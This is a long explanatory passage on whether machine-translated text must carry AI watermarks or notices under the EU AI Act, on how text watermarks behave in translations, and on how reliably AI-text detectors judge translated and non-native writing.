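A tournament with a single round shows how much this matters. The software draws two candidates, and the one with the higher score goes into the text. Let c be the chance that both draws produce the same token. When they do, there is only one score, which is 1 half of the time. When the two tokens differ, the winner has a 1 unless both scores are 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected score is therefore

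c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 0.75 = 0.75 − 0.25c

Text without the watermark averages 0.50, whoever wrote it. Over 400 tokens, that average typically strays from 0.50 by 0.5 / √400 = 0.025 (the standard error). If c is 0.6, a watermarked text averages 0.60, four standard errors above an unmarked one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) puts the chance of an unmarked text scoring that high at about 3 in 100,000. If c is 0.9, a watermarked text averages 0.525, only one standard error above 0.50, and roughly one unmarked text in six would score as high.

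The opening line of the Polish post can be worked through in the same way. Its probabilities were invented, and a few more are needed here. "Yesterday" and "A" share the probability not assigned to "Something", a third adjective has the 0.2 not assigned to "stupid" or "silly", and every later token has one alternative.

| Token | Probability | Chance that both draws coincide | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
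| Something | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| stupid | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| happened | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| to | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| me | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| yesterday | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The first two words provide a little over 70% of the signal. A marked 400-token post with this much freedom in word choice throughout would score, on average, about 2.9 standard errors above an unmarked one.

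With a threshold that allows 1% false positives, the detector would catch about 96% of 400-token texts when c is 0.6, about 71% when it is 0.71, and about 9% when it is 0.9. If the publisher's 1,000 Spanish texts were all 400 tokens long and a single watermarked model had produced the 100 machine translations, then with c at 0.6 the detector would flag 96 of those translations and 9 human ones. 91% of its flags would be right, compared with 36% when Claude judged by style. With c at 0.9, it would flag 9 of each, so half of its flags would be right.

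Length can make up for limited freedom in word choice, but slowly. The distance from 0.50, in standard errors, is 0.5 × (1 − c) × √T for a text of T tokens. A translation with c = 0.9 would need 6,400 tokens to reach the four standard errors that a freer text reaches in 400. If the only choice in each 15-token sentence of the Polish post is one word with three equally good options, the whole post would average only about half a standard error above unmarked text, even with 200 trillion good translations. Actual translations leave more choice than that.

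A real detector also does better than this one-round version because it uses 30 scores per token, one from each of 30 rounds. If every round were as informative as the first, the distance would grow by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. The actual gain is smaller because the candidates that survive the early rounds are increasingly likely to be the same word. Extra rounds do nothing for a word such as "Mathematica", where all the candidates are the same from the start.

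In most cases, a translation probably carries a weaker mark than an essay the same model wrote freely, because the source text leaves the model far fewer choices for each word. The difference probably depends on the material. A model may have nearly as much freedom translating a novel as writing a story, but much less translating a patent.

No company appears to have published detection rates for translations. The closest measurements come from OpenAI, whose watermark, textGrain, works through the model's word choices. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, with a target of 1% false positives. OpenAI described the rates as "substantially lower" for mathematics and other content with less flexible wording.

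The target language also matters. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, says that settings tuned on English can't be reused for Chinese as they are. The method carries over, but the developers would have to retune it because Chinese has a different vocabulary and different statistics. Detection rates from English psychology texts are thus doubly uncertain as a guide to a Chinese translation of a contract. Outsiders could measure at least part of this, because Google has released SynthID Text as open source. They could use an open model to produce watermarked essays and translations of the same length, and compare how often the detector finds the watermark in each.

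### Whether the watermark makes the writing worse

Anthropic's plan drew fierce criticism in August 2026, much of it about quality. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), a post on a technology blog, argues that a tool must not give up any clarity or meaning to embed hidden clues about a text's origin. Some critics add that a watermark by definition makes a text worse because it influences word choice.

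*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the drafters' reply, which the news site Euractiv first reported. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had therefore discussed the 200-token threshold with the major providers. Her colleague Dino Pedreschi agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also denied that the rules make AI writing worse.

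The way the watermark works explains why longer texts should be safe, though the reply doesn't. Li's example is a model that gives "warm" and "cold" an even chance as the next word. With half the possible keys, the watermark raises the chance of "warm" to 70%, and with the other half it lowers that chance to 30%. Over all keys, each word still comes up half the time. A particular text will differ from the one the model would otherwise have written, but its words come from the same probabilities. The same is true of the Polish post, where "stupid" and "silly" are not quite interchangeable and an author could reasonably mind which one appears, but without the watermark a random number would have chosen between them.

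Other designs can damage the text. The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a permitted half and a "red list". If the model never used a red-list token, 16 tokens would be enough to put the count of permitted tokens four standard errors above chance. But the model would sometimes have to avoid the only correct word, which in a translation could mean changing a name or a medical term.

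A watermark can make a model's output less varied. In some earlier designs, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so a user who asks for a second version may get much the same text. That would be a nuisance for a translator who wants several versions of a sentence. OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a watermark that does not distort the word probabilities and uses several hidden sets of keys to keep the output varied.

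The direct evidence suggests that watermarking does not noticeably reduce quality, though it comes from companies with an interest in the result. Google DeepMind used the watermark for part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. According to Fan, OpenAI found no practically significant loss for its Astra model across a range of benchmarks. Thumbs-up ratings would probably not reveal a slightly worse choice of adjective, and literary translation would be a stricter test because such choices matter most there.

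### What the companies do now

Anthropic has gone furthest in marking the text its models generate. Its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Opus 3 and every model from the 4.5 generation onwards as watermarked. The mark applies worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. It also covers the current models when they are used through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

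Anthropic also says that translations carry the watermark because "every word is chosen by Claude", while a text that Claude has only proofread may have too few new words for the watermark to register. That is a sound reason for watermarking translations, but it doesn't show that the detector will find the watermark in them. Claude can choose every word without having several good words to choose from, as Anthropic's own *Principia* example illustrates.

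Critics have complained that the policy is too broad. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could carry an AI signature even if Claude only tidied or translated them. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point about proofreading, which the Act exempts. On Techdirt, Mike Masnick argued that the burden will fall mostly on people who use the tools properly. The Polish author, whose ideas are their own, is the kind of user these critics have in mind.

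OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and is introducing it in stages. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October and described by Rijo, eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU were to get the watermark over the following weeks, whatever their subscription. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI hasn't published the eligibility criteria or said whether translations meet them.

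The English translation of the same Polish post could therefore be watermarked or not, for reasons its readers can't see. If the author used a current Claude model, the translation carries a watermark wherever the author lives. If the author used ChatGPT, it may carry one if they are in Warsaw and probably won't if they are in Chicago. If they used a translation app built on OpenAI's models, it depends on whether the app's developer turned watermarking on.

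Google began marking text earlier than either. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reported that Google already uses SynthID for most of its AI-generated text, and listed Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that had agreed to the Code. It is unclear whether Google Translate's output carries the mark. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a text watermark of its own, although Claude's output is marked when customers use it through Microsoft's Foundry service. Mistral, the French AI company, published its method on 2 December, the day the transition period ended, and reports detection rates of 91% to 95% with 0.1% false positives.

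DeepL, whose main business is translation, also doesn't appear to have announced a mark. The SynthID method may not suit every dedicated translation system, because it uses a key to control the random choice of tokens. A system that always keeps the most probable partial translations makes no random choices, so its provider would need a different kind of watermark, or would have to start sampling and accept some variation in the output.

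### Who can check

Few readers can check a text for these marks. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for selected companies that have to check their own output. OpenAI considers applications to use its detector from researchers and expert organisations case by case. The detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, without revealing the user or the prompt. OpenAI does not offer it publicly because it could miss marks or produce false positives.

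Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Aaronson, whose proposal started this line of work, told the news site EUobserver he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. Ball objects that a company can comply fully with Article 50(2) while the person looking at the content learns nothing. Marking text at the source was supposed to spare readers from guessing, but for now it mostly helps experts who have access to detection tools.

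Even if detectors were public, readers would need to know which one to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, such as DeepSeek's, each marking its output with its own key. Someone who finds a post on social media would then have to try a hundred detectors. The Code's drafters foresaw the problem and gave signatories until 2 February 2027 to solve it. Companies can build a shared detector, adopt a standard way of passing a query to the right one, or add a publicly readable signpost to the text that identifies which company's detector to use. The signpost and the watermark would both rely on the same limited choice of words, so short or tightly constrained translations may have no room for a signpost.

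Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that translating or rewriting a text can also erase its mark. If one company's model writes an essay in Polish and another company's model translates it into English, the translation may carry only the second company's mark.

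## The view that translation is assistance and needs no mark

Anthropic watermarks translations because Claude chooses every word in them. People who regard translation as mere assistance care more about where the claims come from. The claims in the Polish post come from its author, so a reader who takes the English version as that person's account of yesterday is right. If the author had asked a chatbot to make up a post about something silly, the English might look much the same, but the reader would believe in an event that never happened.

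The EU's reasons for its transparency rules fit this distinction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list reducing impersonation, deception and fraud among the rules' aims, and a faithful translation doesn't deceive anyone about what its author thinks. The Commission also exempts synthetic voices for people with disabilities from marking, as long as the software only transforms what the person wanted to say. Software generates the whole voice, but the message is the speaker's. Translation software does much the same for someone who can't write English.

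The comparison is weaker when the translation is wrong. When language models misread an Italian future tense in *Pinocchio* and turned a guess into a prediction, the English text contained a claim the author never made. *Is machine-translated content "AI-generated" under the EU AI Act?* (2026), a guide from Locize, which sells translation-management software, opposes the assistance view, arguing that a translation is new text in a language the source never existed in and that any word of it can be wrong. Slator reported that during the negotiations on the AI Act, CEATL, the European association of literary translators, went further and called machines "translatoids" that don't translate but "generate textual material".

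Human translators also misread future tenses, and this doesn't make them the book's authors. Mistakes are a good reason to have someone check a translation, but they don't make the software its author.

### The two exceptions in Article 50(2)

The duty to mark does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they only help with standard editing, or "do not substantially alter the input data" or its meaning. The European Commission explains the exceptions in paragraphs 89 to 93 of the text it published on 20 July 2026, and the examples after paragraph 92 include "AI-generated translations of text" among the exempt cases. Providers must still mark summaries, and paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning of a text.

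The Commission gives one list of examples for both exceptions and doesn't say which of them covers translation. Standard editing is a poor fit. The Commission describes it as preparing existing content for publication, for instance through small edits to grammar and readability, without generating anything new, whereas translation software replaces every word. Translations must therefore qualify because the software leaves the input or its meaning substantially unaltered, and that wording has at least three possible readings:

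- The input and its meaning must both survive. A translation then needs a mark, because none of the Polish wording is left.
- It is enough if one of them survives. A translation is then exempt because its meaning survives. But software that deletes the word "not" from a sentence would be exempt too, because it leaves nearly all of the input alone.
- Both must survive, but a change of language doesn't count as altering the input. A translation is then exempt, and deleting "not" isn't.

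In paragraph 91 of its Guidelines, the Commission calls an alteration substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input or its meaning, so preserving only one of them is not enough. Since the Commission exempts translations anyway, it must assume that changing the language leaves the input intact. That assumption is sensible, but it isn't stated in the Act. The Guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the Act means, could decide that a text has been altered if every word has been replaced.

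The exemption applies to individual outputs, not whole products. Under paragraph 92, a chatbot that both writes essays and makes minor changes to existing text needs marks only on the essays. The provider therefore has to know before the model starts writing whether the reply will be a faithful translation, which is difficult when a user writes "translate this and make it funnier". The exemption allows a company to avoid this problem by marking everything, as Anthropic does. The decision is easier for a dedicated translation service, since nearly everything it produces is a translation. That may be one reason DeepL doesn't appear to have announced a watermark.

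### A late change

Ten weeks earlier, the European Commission (2026) had taken the opposite view. Its draft of 8 May listed AI-generated translations and summaries first among the changes that providers must mark. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, in a commentary published by Conventus Law (2026), concluded that the duty covered single-purpose tools such as translation engines, and that many of their vendors would have to reconsider their position. The law firm Covington also counted translations among the changes that needed a mark.

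The definitions of the two exceptions are almost word for word the same in the draft (paragraphs 84 and 85) and in the July text (90 and 91). The Commission applied the same test to translation twice and got different answers. Translation was also only one of several examples to change sides:

| What the AI system does | Draft of 8 May | Text of 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Translates a text | Mark | Exempt |
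| Summarises a text | Mark | Mark |
| Blurs faces in a picture | Mark | Exempt |
| Turns a black-and-white picture into colour | Mark | Exempt |

This looks more like a general narrowing of the duty than a decision about translation in particular.

In its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) asked for an exemption for "simple translation aids", drafts for internal use and spelling checks. It argued that companies use such tools in routine work, and that "if everything requires marking, no one will pay attention to the markers". The second argument applies better to visible labels than to watermarks, which readers never see.

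The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, made a better argument in its *Consultation Response* (2026). It objected that the translation example contradicted the draft's own definitions, which depend on whether the content has materially changed. It was also worried about banks that work across borders, and asked how marks would fit documents whose format is set by law, such as the information sheets for retail investors. AFME also wanted the Commission to stop treating changes of style or structure as substantial, but the Commission kept style in both definitions.

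On 3 July, a month after the consultation had closed, four technology associations asked in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that AI-assisted translations and summaries should not automatically trigger marking. The Guidelines adopted this position for translations only. They mention input from stakeholders but give no reason for the change. Locize attributes it to objections raised in the consultation, which is plausible given the timing but would not explain why the Commission accepted the argument for translations and rejected it for summaries. The most likely reason is that a summary leaves things out, which requires a decision about what matters in the original.

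### Loose translation and localisation

According to paragraph 90, editing is no longer standard if it materially changes a text in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Style is also a factor in deciding whether an alteration is substantial. If any change of style were enough, few machine translations would be exempt. Scalena and colleagues' classifiers recognised the machine's style, and Li and colleagues' experts found many of the translations too literal. But these experiments compared translations with other writing in the target language and didn't measure how much of the author's own style had survived, which would be closer to the Commission's test.

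Even a good translator can't always keep both style and meaning. Of the two Chinese versions of the *Oliver Twist* sentence, the stiff one loses the tone, while the natural one changes the meaning by making the bystanders afraid. If either kind of change took a text out of the exemption, hardly any translation would qualify, so the Commission must have larger changes in mind.

Commentators disagree on whether the exemption for translation has any conditions. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, lists AI-generated translations as a separate exemption, alongside editing that leaves substance and meaning unchanged. Lara Translate, a translation company, concludes more cautiously in its guide *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation* that translations will "generally" not need marking. Locize warns that a translation that condenses the source or gives it a different angle can require marking after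 all. The Commission attaches no condition to its example, which supports Stephenson Harwood's reading. But an unconditional exemption would let anyone avoid a mark by asking for a rewrite in another language, so Locize's reading is better.

Localisation, which means adapting a text for readers in another country, falls somewhere between translation and rewriting. The Polish author could give the model any of these instructions:

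| Instruction | Does the provider have to mark the result? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translate this into English | No | The Commission's own example |
| Translate it and add dollar prices after the złoty prices | Probably not | The author's claims stay the same |
| Translate it and replace the Polish TV presenter with an American one | Unclear | The joke may survive, but the facts change |
| Translate it and make it funnier | Probably | The style changes, and perhaps the meaning |
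| Translate it and cut it to five sentences | Yes, if the result is long enough | It is a summary |
| Translate it and add an argument against my critics | Yes | The model writes new content |

The Commission has given examples for plain translations, summaries and rewriting. Its general tests, which it says to apply case by case, cover the instructions in between. A five-sentence summary might fall below the Code's 200-token threshold and go unmarked anyway. Much of what localisation companies translate falls outside the marking duty, because paragraph 68 excludes single words, image captions and the labels of buttons and menus.

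The view that translation adds nothing also assumes that a person wrote the original. Suppose a chatbot writes a watermarked English essay, and its user puts it through a separate translation service to get a German version. Translation can erase the watermark, and the service is exempt from adding its own. The German essay, which no person wrote or translated, may then carry no mark.

The Commission limits the exemption for synthetic voices to "authentic human input", but for translations it refers only to translations "of text", so the exemption could also cover translations of AI-generated text. A similar limit for translations would be hard to apply, since a translation service usually can't tell who wrote the text it receives. It could at least check for other companies' watermarks once a shared detector exists. This gap is a better argument for marking translations than the occasional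 mistranslation, because it affects the texts that the duty is meant to cover.

### The separate duty to tell readers

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. If they use AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must tell readers. Readers must be able to see the notice without any special tool, so a watermark doesn't count. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

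The European Commission interprets the terms broadly in paragraph 131. A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. It informs the public if it conveys facts, knowledge or opinions. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and scientific or cultural developments that people may want to debate. The rule does not cover fantasy novels or advertisements that make no claims about matters such as health.

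Article 50(4) doesn't repeat the exceptions for standard editing and unaltered meaning. A publisher might still argue that a faithful translation neither generates nor manipulates text. The Guidelines don't clarify those terms here, referring instead to section 4.2.1, which is about marking techniques. But their examples of text that needs no notice include a human-reviewed, AI-supported translation of a human-written article, which wasn't in the draft. The translation wouldn't need the review if the rule didn't cover translations. An unreviewed machine translation of an article on a matter of public interest therefore probably needs a notice, and Locize reads the Guidelines the same way.

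The same English text can be mere assistance for the company that runs the model and AI-generated text for the newspaper that publishes it, because the two duties deal with different risks. A health article with a mistranslated dosage can hurt people even if every idea in it is the author's, and the publisher is the one who knows whether anybody has checked the translation.

A publisher can leave out the notice if two conditions are met. A person must have reviewed the text, or an editor must have exercised control over it, and some person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. Paragraphs 134 to 138 set a fairly high standard:

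- The reviewer must examine the substance of the text, with relevant knowledge of the subject, and check the facts.
- Spell-checking, automated review and approval without real engagement don't count.
- If an AI system makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.
- The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy for the public to find.

The Commission requires reviewers to know the subject, but it doesn't mention languages. A doctor who reads no Polish could check the medical facts in the English version of a Polish article and approve it without noticing that the original author was only guessing. Locize sensibly advises publishers to use reviewers who know both the subject and the language, but the Guidelines don't clearly require this.

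These rules don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity, or does it as part of a trade or freelance job, counts as a professional (paragraph 19). The exclusion covers only the user, so the company behind the model still has its own duties.

### Three cases

For the Polish post, the model's provider doesn't have to mark a plain translation, though some providers may watermark the text anyway. The author doesn't have to tell readers that AI translated it, because the use is personal and a post about something silly that happened yesterday is hardly a matter of public interest.

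If the post were about the closure of the local hospital, on a forum that anyone can read, it would concern a matter of public interest. In a footnote to its May draft, the European Commission denied the personal-use exclusion in such situations, so the author would have needed a notice. The Commission dropped the footnote from the July text, which even gives deepfakes that private individuals share on social media as an example of excluded use. An ordinary member of the forum can therefore post the translation without a notice.

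The answer changes if the author also publishes the post in a paid newsletter. They would then need either a notice, or a proper review and someone to take editorial responsibility. Nothing in the Guidelines stops the author from doing the review and taking responsibility themselves. The Polish author is a good reviewer in one respect, because they know the subject and what the post was supposed to say. But if their English is too weak to notice that a sentence has changed its meaning, their approval means little, and a regulator could reasonably reject it.

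A German newspaper uses software to translate its report on a town council decision for its English website. Local politics is a matter of public interest, and the newspaper is using the software professionally. Its editor approved the German report before the software translated it. Under paragraph 136, text that AI has reformulated after the editor's approval counts as AI-generated or manipulated, so the newspaper must either add a notice to the English version or have someone review it.

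The Commission calls fact-checking a minimum requirement of a review. If reporters have already checked the German text, comparing the English with it should be enough, since the translation is the only new source of error, though the Guidelines don't confirm this. After a proper review, the newspaper doesn't have to tell readers that software translated the article, so they may never find out.

The newspaper remains responsible if a freelancer runs the software on its behalf and under its control. If the newspaper orders a finished translation from an agency and has no say in whether the agency uses AI, it probably isn't a deployer. The Commission's example, in paragraph 14, is a company that commissions an advertisement. If a reader in London translates the German page with their own browser, the newspaper doesn't need to provide a notice.

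**A translated health notice.** The health office of a Polish city warns residents to boil their tap water and uses a language model to translate the warning into Ukrainian. Public health is on the Commission's list, and public authorities can be deployers. According to the Guidelines, a weather service must label an AI-generated storm warning unless someone has reviewed it, while an AI-generated safety warning that an official has approved needs no label. A translation is harder to approve because the official responsible may not read Ukrainian. Signing the Polish version is not enough, for the same reason as at the newspaper.

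The health office doesn't have to wait for a translator, because it can publish the Ukrainian warning immediately with a notice. It might also have another program translate the warning back into Polish for the official to read. It is uncertain whether this counts as human review. The official would be examining the substance of the warning, but only through a second program, which could hide a mistake or add one. Adding the notice is safer until a court or regulator decides.

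The notice can also get lost when someone copies the Ukrainian text into a chat group without it. The text may then contain no sign that software translated it, because the provider was free not to add a watermark. The Commission encourages platforms and others who pass on AI-generated content to preserve its labels, but the AI Act doesn't require them to.

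## Whether a detected style or watermark shows who wrote a text

Suppose the health office had used Claude to translate its warning into Ukrainian, and someone with access to Anthropic's detector checked the copy in the chat group. A positive result would mean that Claude very probably chose the Ukrainian words. It would be no evidence of whether Claude or a water engineer decided that residents should boil their tap water. Much of the disagreement about AI text is about whether the wording shows who is behind it.

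Anthropic warns that when its watermark is detected in a text, "Claude may not be the original author", because people also use Claude to proofread, translate, summarise and convert files. The output can carry the watermark even if the ideas, text or data came from elsewhere, and someone may have since edited it or combined it with other material. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring customers who fear false accusations, but the way the watermark works supports the warning. The detector never receives the prompt, so it can't distinguish a request to write a post from a request to translate one.

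### Four kinds of text

Schools and publishers are more likely to have AI-text detectors than machine-translation detectors. AI-text detectors are trained on human writing and on text that chatbots composed themselves. The table shows the result to expect from each type of style detector, and from a watermark check, for four kinds of text.

| Text | AI-text detector | Machine-translation detector | Watermark check |
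|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, machine-translated (the Polish post in a chatbot's English) | Usually "human", with more false alarms than for untranslated writing | Often "machine" if the text is long | Positive if the model adds a mark and had enough choice of words |
| Machine-written, machine-translated (a chatbot's English essay that another program turned into German) | Uncertain, since the ideas are the chatbot's but the German wording isn't | Often "machine" if the text is long | The essay's own mark is probably gone, so positive only if the second program adds one |
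| Machine-written, human-translated (the same essay in a German translator's words) | Probably "human" more often than for the English essay | Usually "human" | Negative |
| Human-written, polished by AI | Mostly "human" after light changes, with more flags as the AI replaces more words | No useful answer, because the text isn't a translation | Often negative after proofreading, positive after a full rewrite |

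The top two rows can give identical results, although a person wrote only one of the texts. In the third row, a watermark check finds nothing because the human translator has replaced all the words, even though every idea came from a machine. A style detector might still pick up habits that survive translation, such as frequent use of "not X but Y", but nobody seems to have tested detectors on human translations of chatbot text.

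Some invented numbers show how little a watermark reveals about authorship. A forum receives equal numbers of posts that a chatbot made up and posts that people wrote and a chatbot translated. The model has less choice of words when it translates, so let the detector find the mark in 96% of the made-up posts and 71% of the translated ones. The chance that a marked post is made up is then

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.71) = 57%

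A detected watermark is strong evidence that a model chose a text's words, but weak evidence that the model made up the content. For example, a detector might flag 96% of posts that a model made up, 71% of posts that it translated, and 1% of unmarked text. It would then flag made-up and translated posts 71 to 96 times as often as unmarked text. If made-up and translated posts are equally common, a flagged post has about a 57% chance of being made up, compared with 50% before the check. If translated posts are three times as common, the chance is only 31%.

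### AI as writer and AI as editor

Editing raises the same problem as translation, because a person supplies the ideas and a model supplies some of the words. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested whether a model leaves the same traces in both roles. They collected about 5,000 human-written English texts (Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, and answers and stories from Reddit) and had eight open models write about 40,000 more of the same kinds. Three of the models also produced about 273,000 edited versions of about 1,000 of the human texts, following 31 instructions such as correcting the grammar, paraphrasing or adding detail.

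The researchers reduced each text to 14 simple measurements. A classifier that used only these correctly separated human from model-written texts 91.7% of the time. The model-written texts had a more varied vocabulary and spread their words more evenly, and both differences appeared across most models and kinds of text. Accuracy was lower for some models. It was 79% for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and in a smaller test it was 82% for Gemini 3 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4-mini.

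Edited texts did not have this footprint. Their vocabulary was only slightly more varied than that of the human originals, and their words were spread less evenly. The biggest change was a smaller share of content words, such as nouns and verbs. The researchers used AUC to measure how well the classifier separated each pair of classes. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random text from one class above a random text from the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

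| Pair to separate | The 14 measurements | EditLens, a neural detector of AI editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-written | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited and AI-written | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The study's kinds of editing did not include translation, and all the texts were English, so it gives only indirect evidence of what happens when a model translates. A translation keeps the author's claims and their order, as editing does, but the model chooses every word, as it would when writing a new text.

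There is some evidence for each comparison. The researchers' example prompt for scientific abstracts asks the model to rephrase an existing abstract, and they counted the result as AI-written. Their classifier was still 92.6% accurate on abstracts. If they produced the other AI-written abstracts the same way, rewording a whole human text is enough to leave the footprint. In the Swedish subtitles that Kunz and colleagues studied, however, GPT-5's vocabulary was about as varied as the human translator's, so the main sign of an AI writer was missing. The subtitle study is more relevant because it examined translations, but subtitles are short and the Polish post might turn out differently.

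### AI-text detectors on translated human writing

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested the Polish author's situation directly, in Kazakh. Ozaman used two language models and the dedicated translation system NLLB to translate Russian web texts from before 2022 into Kazakh, then ran four detectors on the resulting 342 passages. Two of the detectors, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, are encoders that Ozaman trained on human and AI-written Kazakh. The other two, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, need no such training and score how predictable a text is to a language model. Ozaman set each detector to flag about 1% of ordinary human Kazakh. The table shows the share of each kind of text that each detector flagged.

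| Detector | Human Russian, machine-translated | Human Kazakh, polished by AI | Human opening, continued by AI | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 17.0% | 6.4% | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| mDeBERTa | 7.9% | 7.7% | 82.5% | 99.0% |
| Binoculars | 8.2% | 7.7% | 35.3% | 49.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.3% | 5.1% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

Three of the four detectors were roughly 8 to 17 times as likely to falsely flag machine translations as ordinary human Kazakh. But mDeBERTa flagged AI-written passages about 12 times as often as translated ones, so its flag is much better evidence of authorship than the watermark in the forum example. This is probably the best case for such a detector, because it had been trained on text from the models whose writing it judged.

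Most of the translations (198 of the 342) came from NLLB, whose output may look less like a chatbot's, so the rates for chatbot translations alone could be higher. The comparison also lacks human translations into Kazakh, which would show whether the detectors flag machine translation in particular or any translation. The 1% baseline is uncertain too, because Ozaman checked 52 of the supposedly human passages and judged that five read like machine translations.

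In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) reports that a classifier using 22 style features wrongly flagged 3.4% of 73 pieces of prose that people had translated into Russian before 2022, compared with 3.8% of all the human texts and 6.6% of the scientific ones. These figures are medians over 18 ways of splitting the collection, and the figure for translations ranged from 1.4% to 12.3%. The classifier was therefore more likely to wrongly flag formal writing than translations. Kirichenko also cites an earlier Russian collection in which detectors recognised freely generated text with 99% accuracy but machine translations with only 62%.

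For a commercial detector, the closest figure is still the single flag in Pangram's own test of 600 translated texts.

The risk of a false accusation also depends on whether the detector was trained on the text's language. Ozaman ran five public detectors, trained on English, on the Kazakh passages. One flagged 81.4% of the human texts. Another, Fakespot, flagged 25.5%. If 5% of the texts a school received were AI-written, 93% of those Fakespot flagged would be human-written.

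Detectors may misfire partly because they mostly measure how typical a text is. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) concludes this even about detectors trained on labelled examples. In its tests, a simple classifier using the internal states of an unmodified language model did at least as well as the detector Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings. Translation software tends to choose probable words, so its output is often typical too, regardless of who had the ideas.

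Some developers define their detector's target so that it excludes translation. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a news-checking tool whose detector is meant to flag only malicious machine-generated text, not legitimate machine translation or grammar correction. That aim is sensible, but the detector receives only the text, and a text's purpose can't be determined from its word frequencies.

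### Writers with limited English

The Polish author could avoid translation software and write the post in their own English, but in 2023 that looked like the riskier choice. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of the Americans'. All seven flagged the same 19.8% of the Chinese students' essays. Liang's team attributed the difference to perplexity, since writers with small vocabularies produce more predictable sentences.

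*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a follow-up in the same research. The detectors flagged far fewer of the Chinese students' essays after ChatGPT made the vocabulary sound more native, and more of the Americans' essays after it simplified the vocabulary. Students could therefore make essays they wrote themselves look more human by having a machine rewrite them.

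Later work has weakened the finding. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) objects that the 2023 dataset was small and cites research in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický repeated the test with Plagramme, a newer commercial detector, and extended it to Czech.

| Essays | Wrongly flagged, average of seven detectors in 2023 | Wrongly flagged by Plagramme |
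|---|---|---|
| English, by Chinese students | 61.3% | 23.1% |
| English, by American eighth-graders | 5.1% | 0% |
| Czech, by learners of Czech | Not tested | 2% |
| Czech, by native schoolchildren | Not tested | 1% |

Two detectors that the researchers built themselves also showed no consistent bias in Czech. The researchers explain that learners' limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable while their mistakes make it less so, and that in Czech, with its complicated word endings, the mistakes had the larger effect. In English the gap has shrunk but is still large, with 21 of 91 students (23.1%) falsely accused.

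*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tests detectors on texts whose wording changed while the author stayed the same, as happens in translation. It compares 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers with versions edited by native speakers for the company Wordvice, where one of the researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised the rate for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered it for another detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The researchers used every detector as supplied, so badly chosen thresholds partly explain the extreme rates. The opposite effects of the same edits are harder to explain if both detectors measure who wrote a text.

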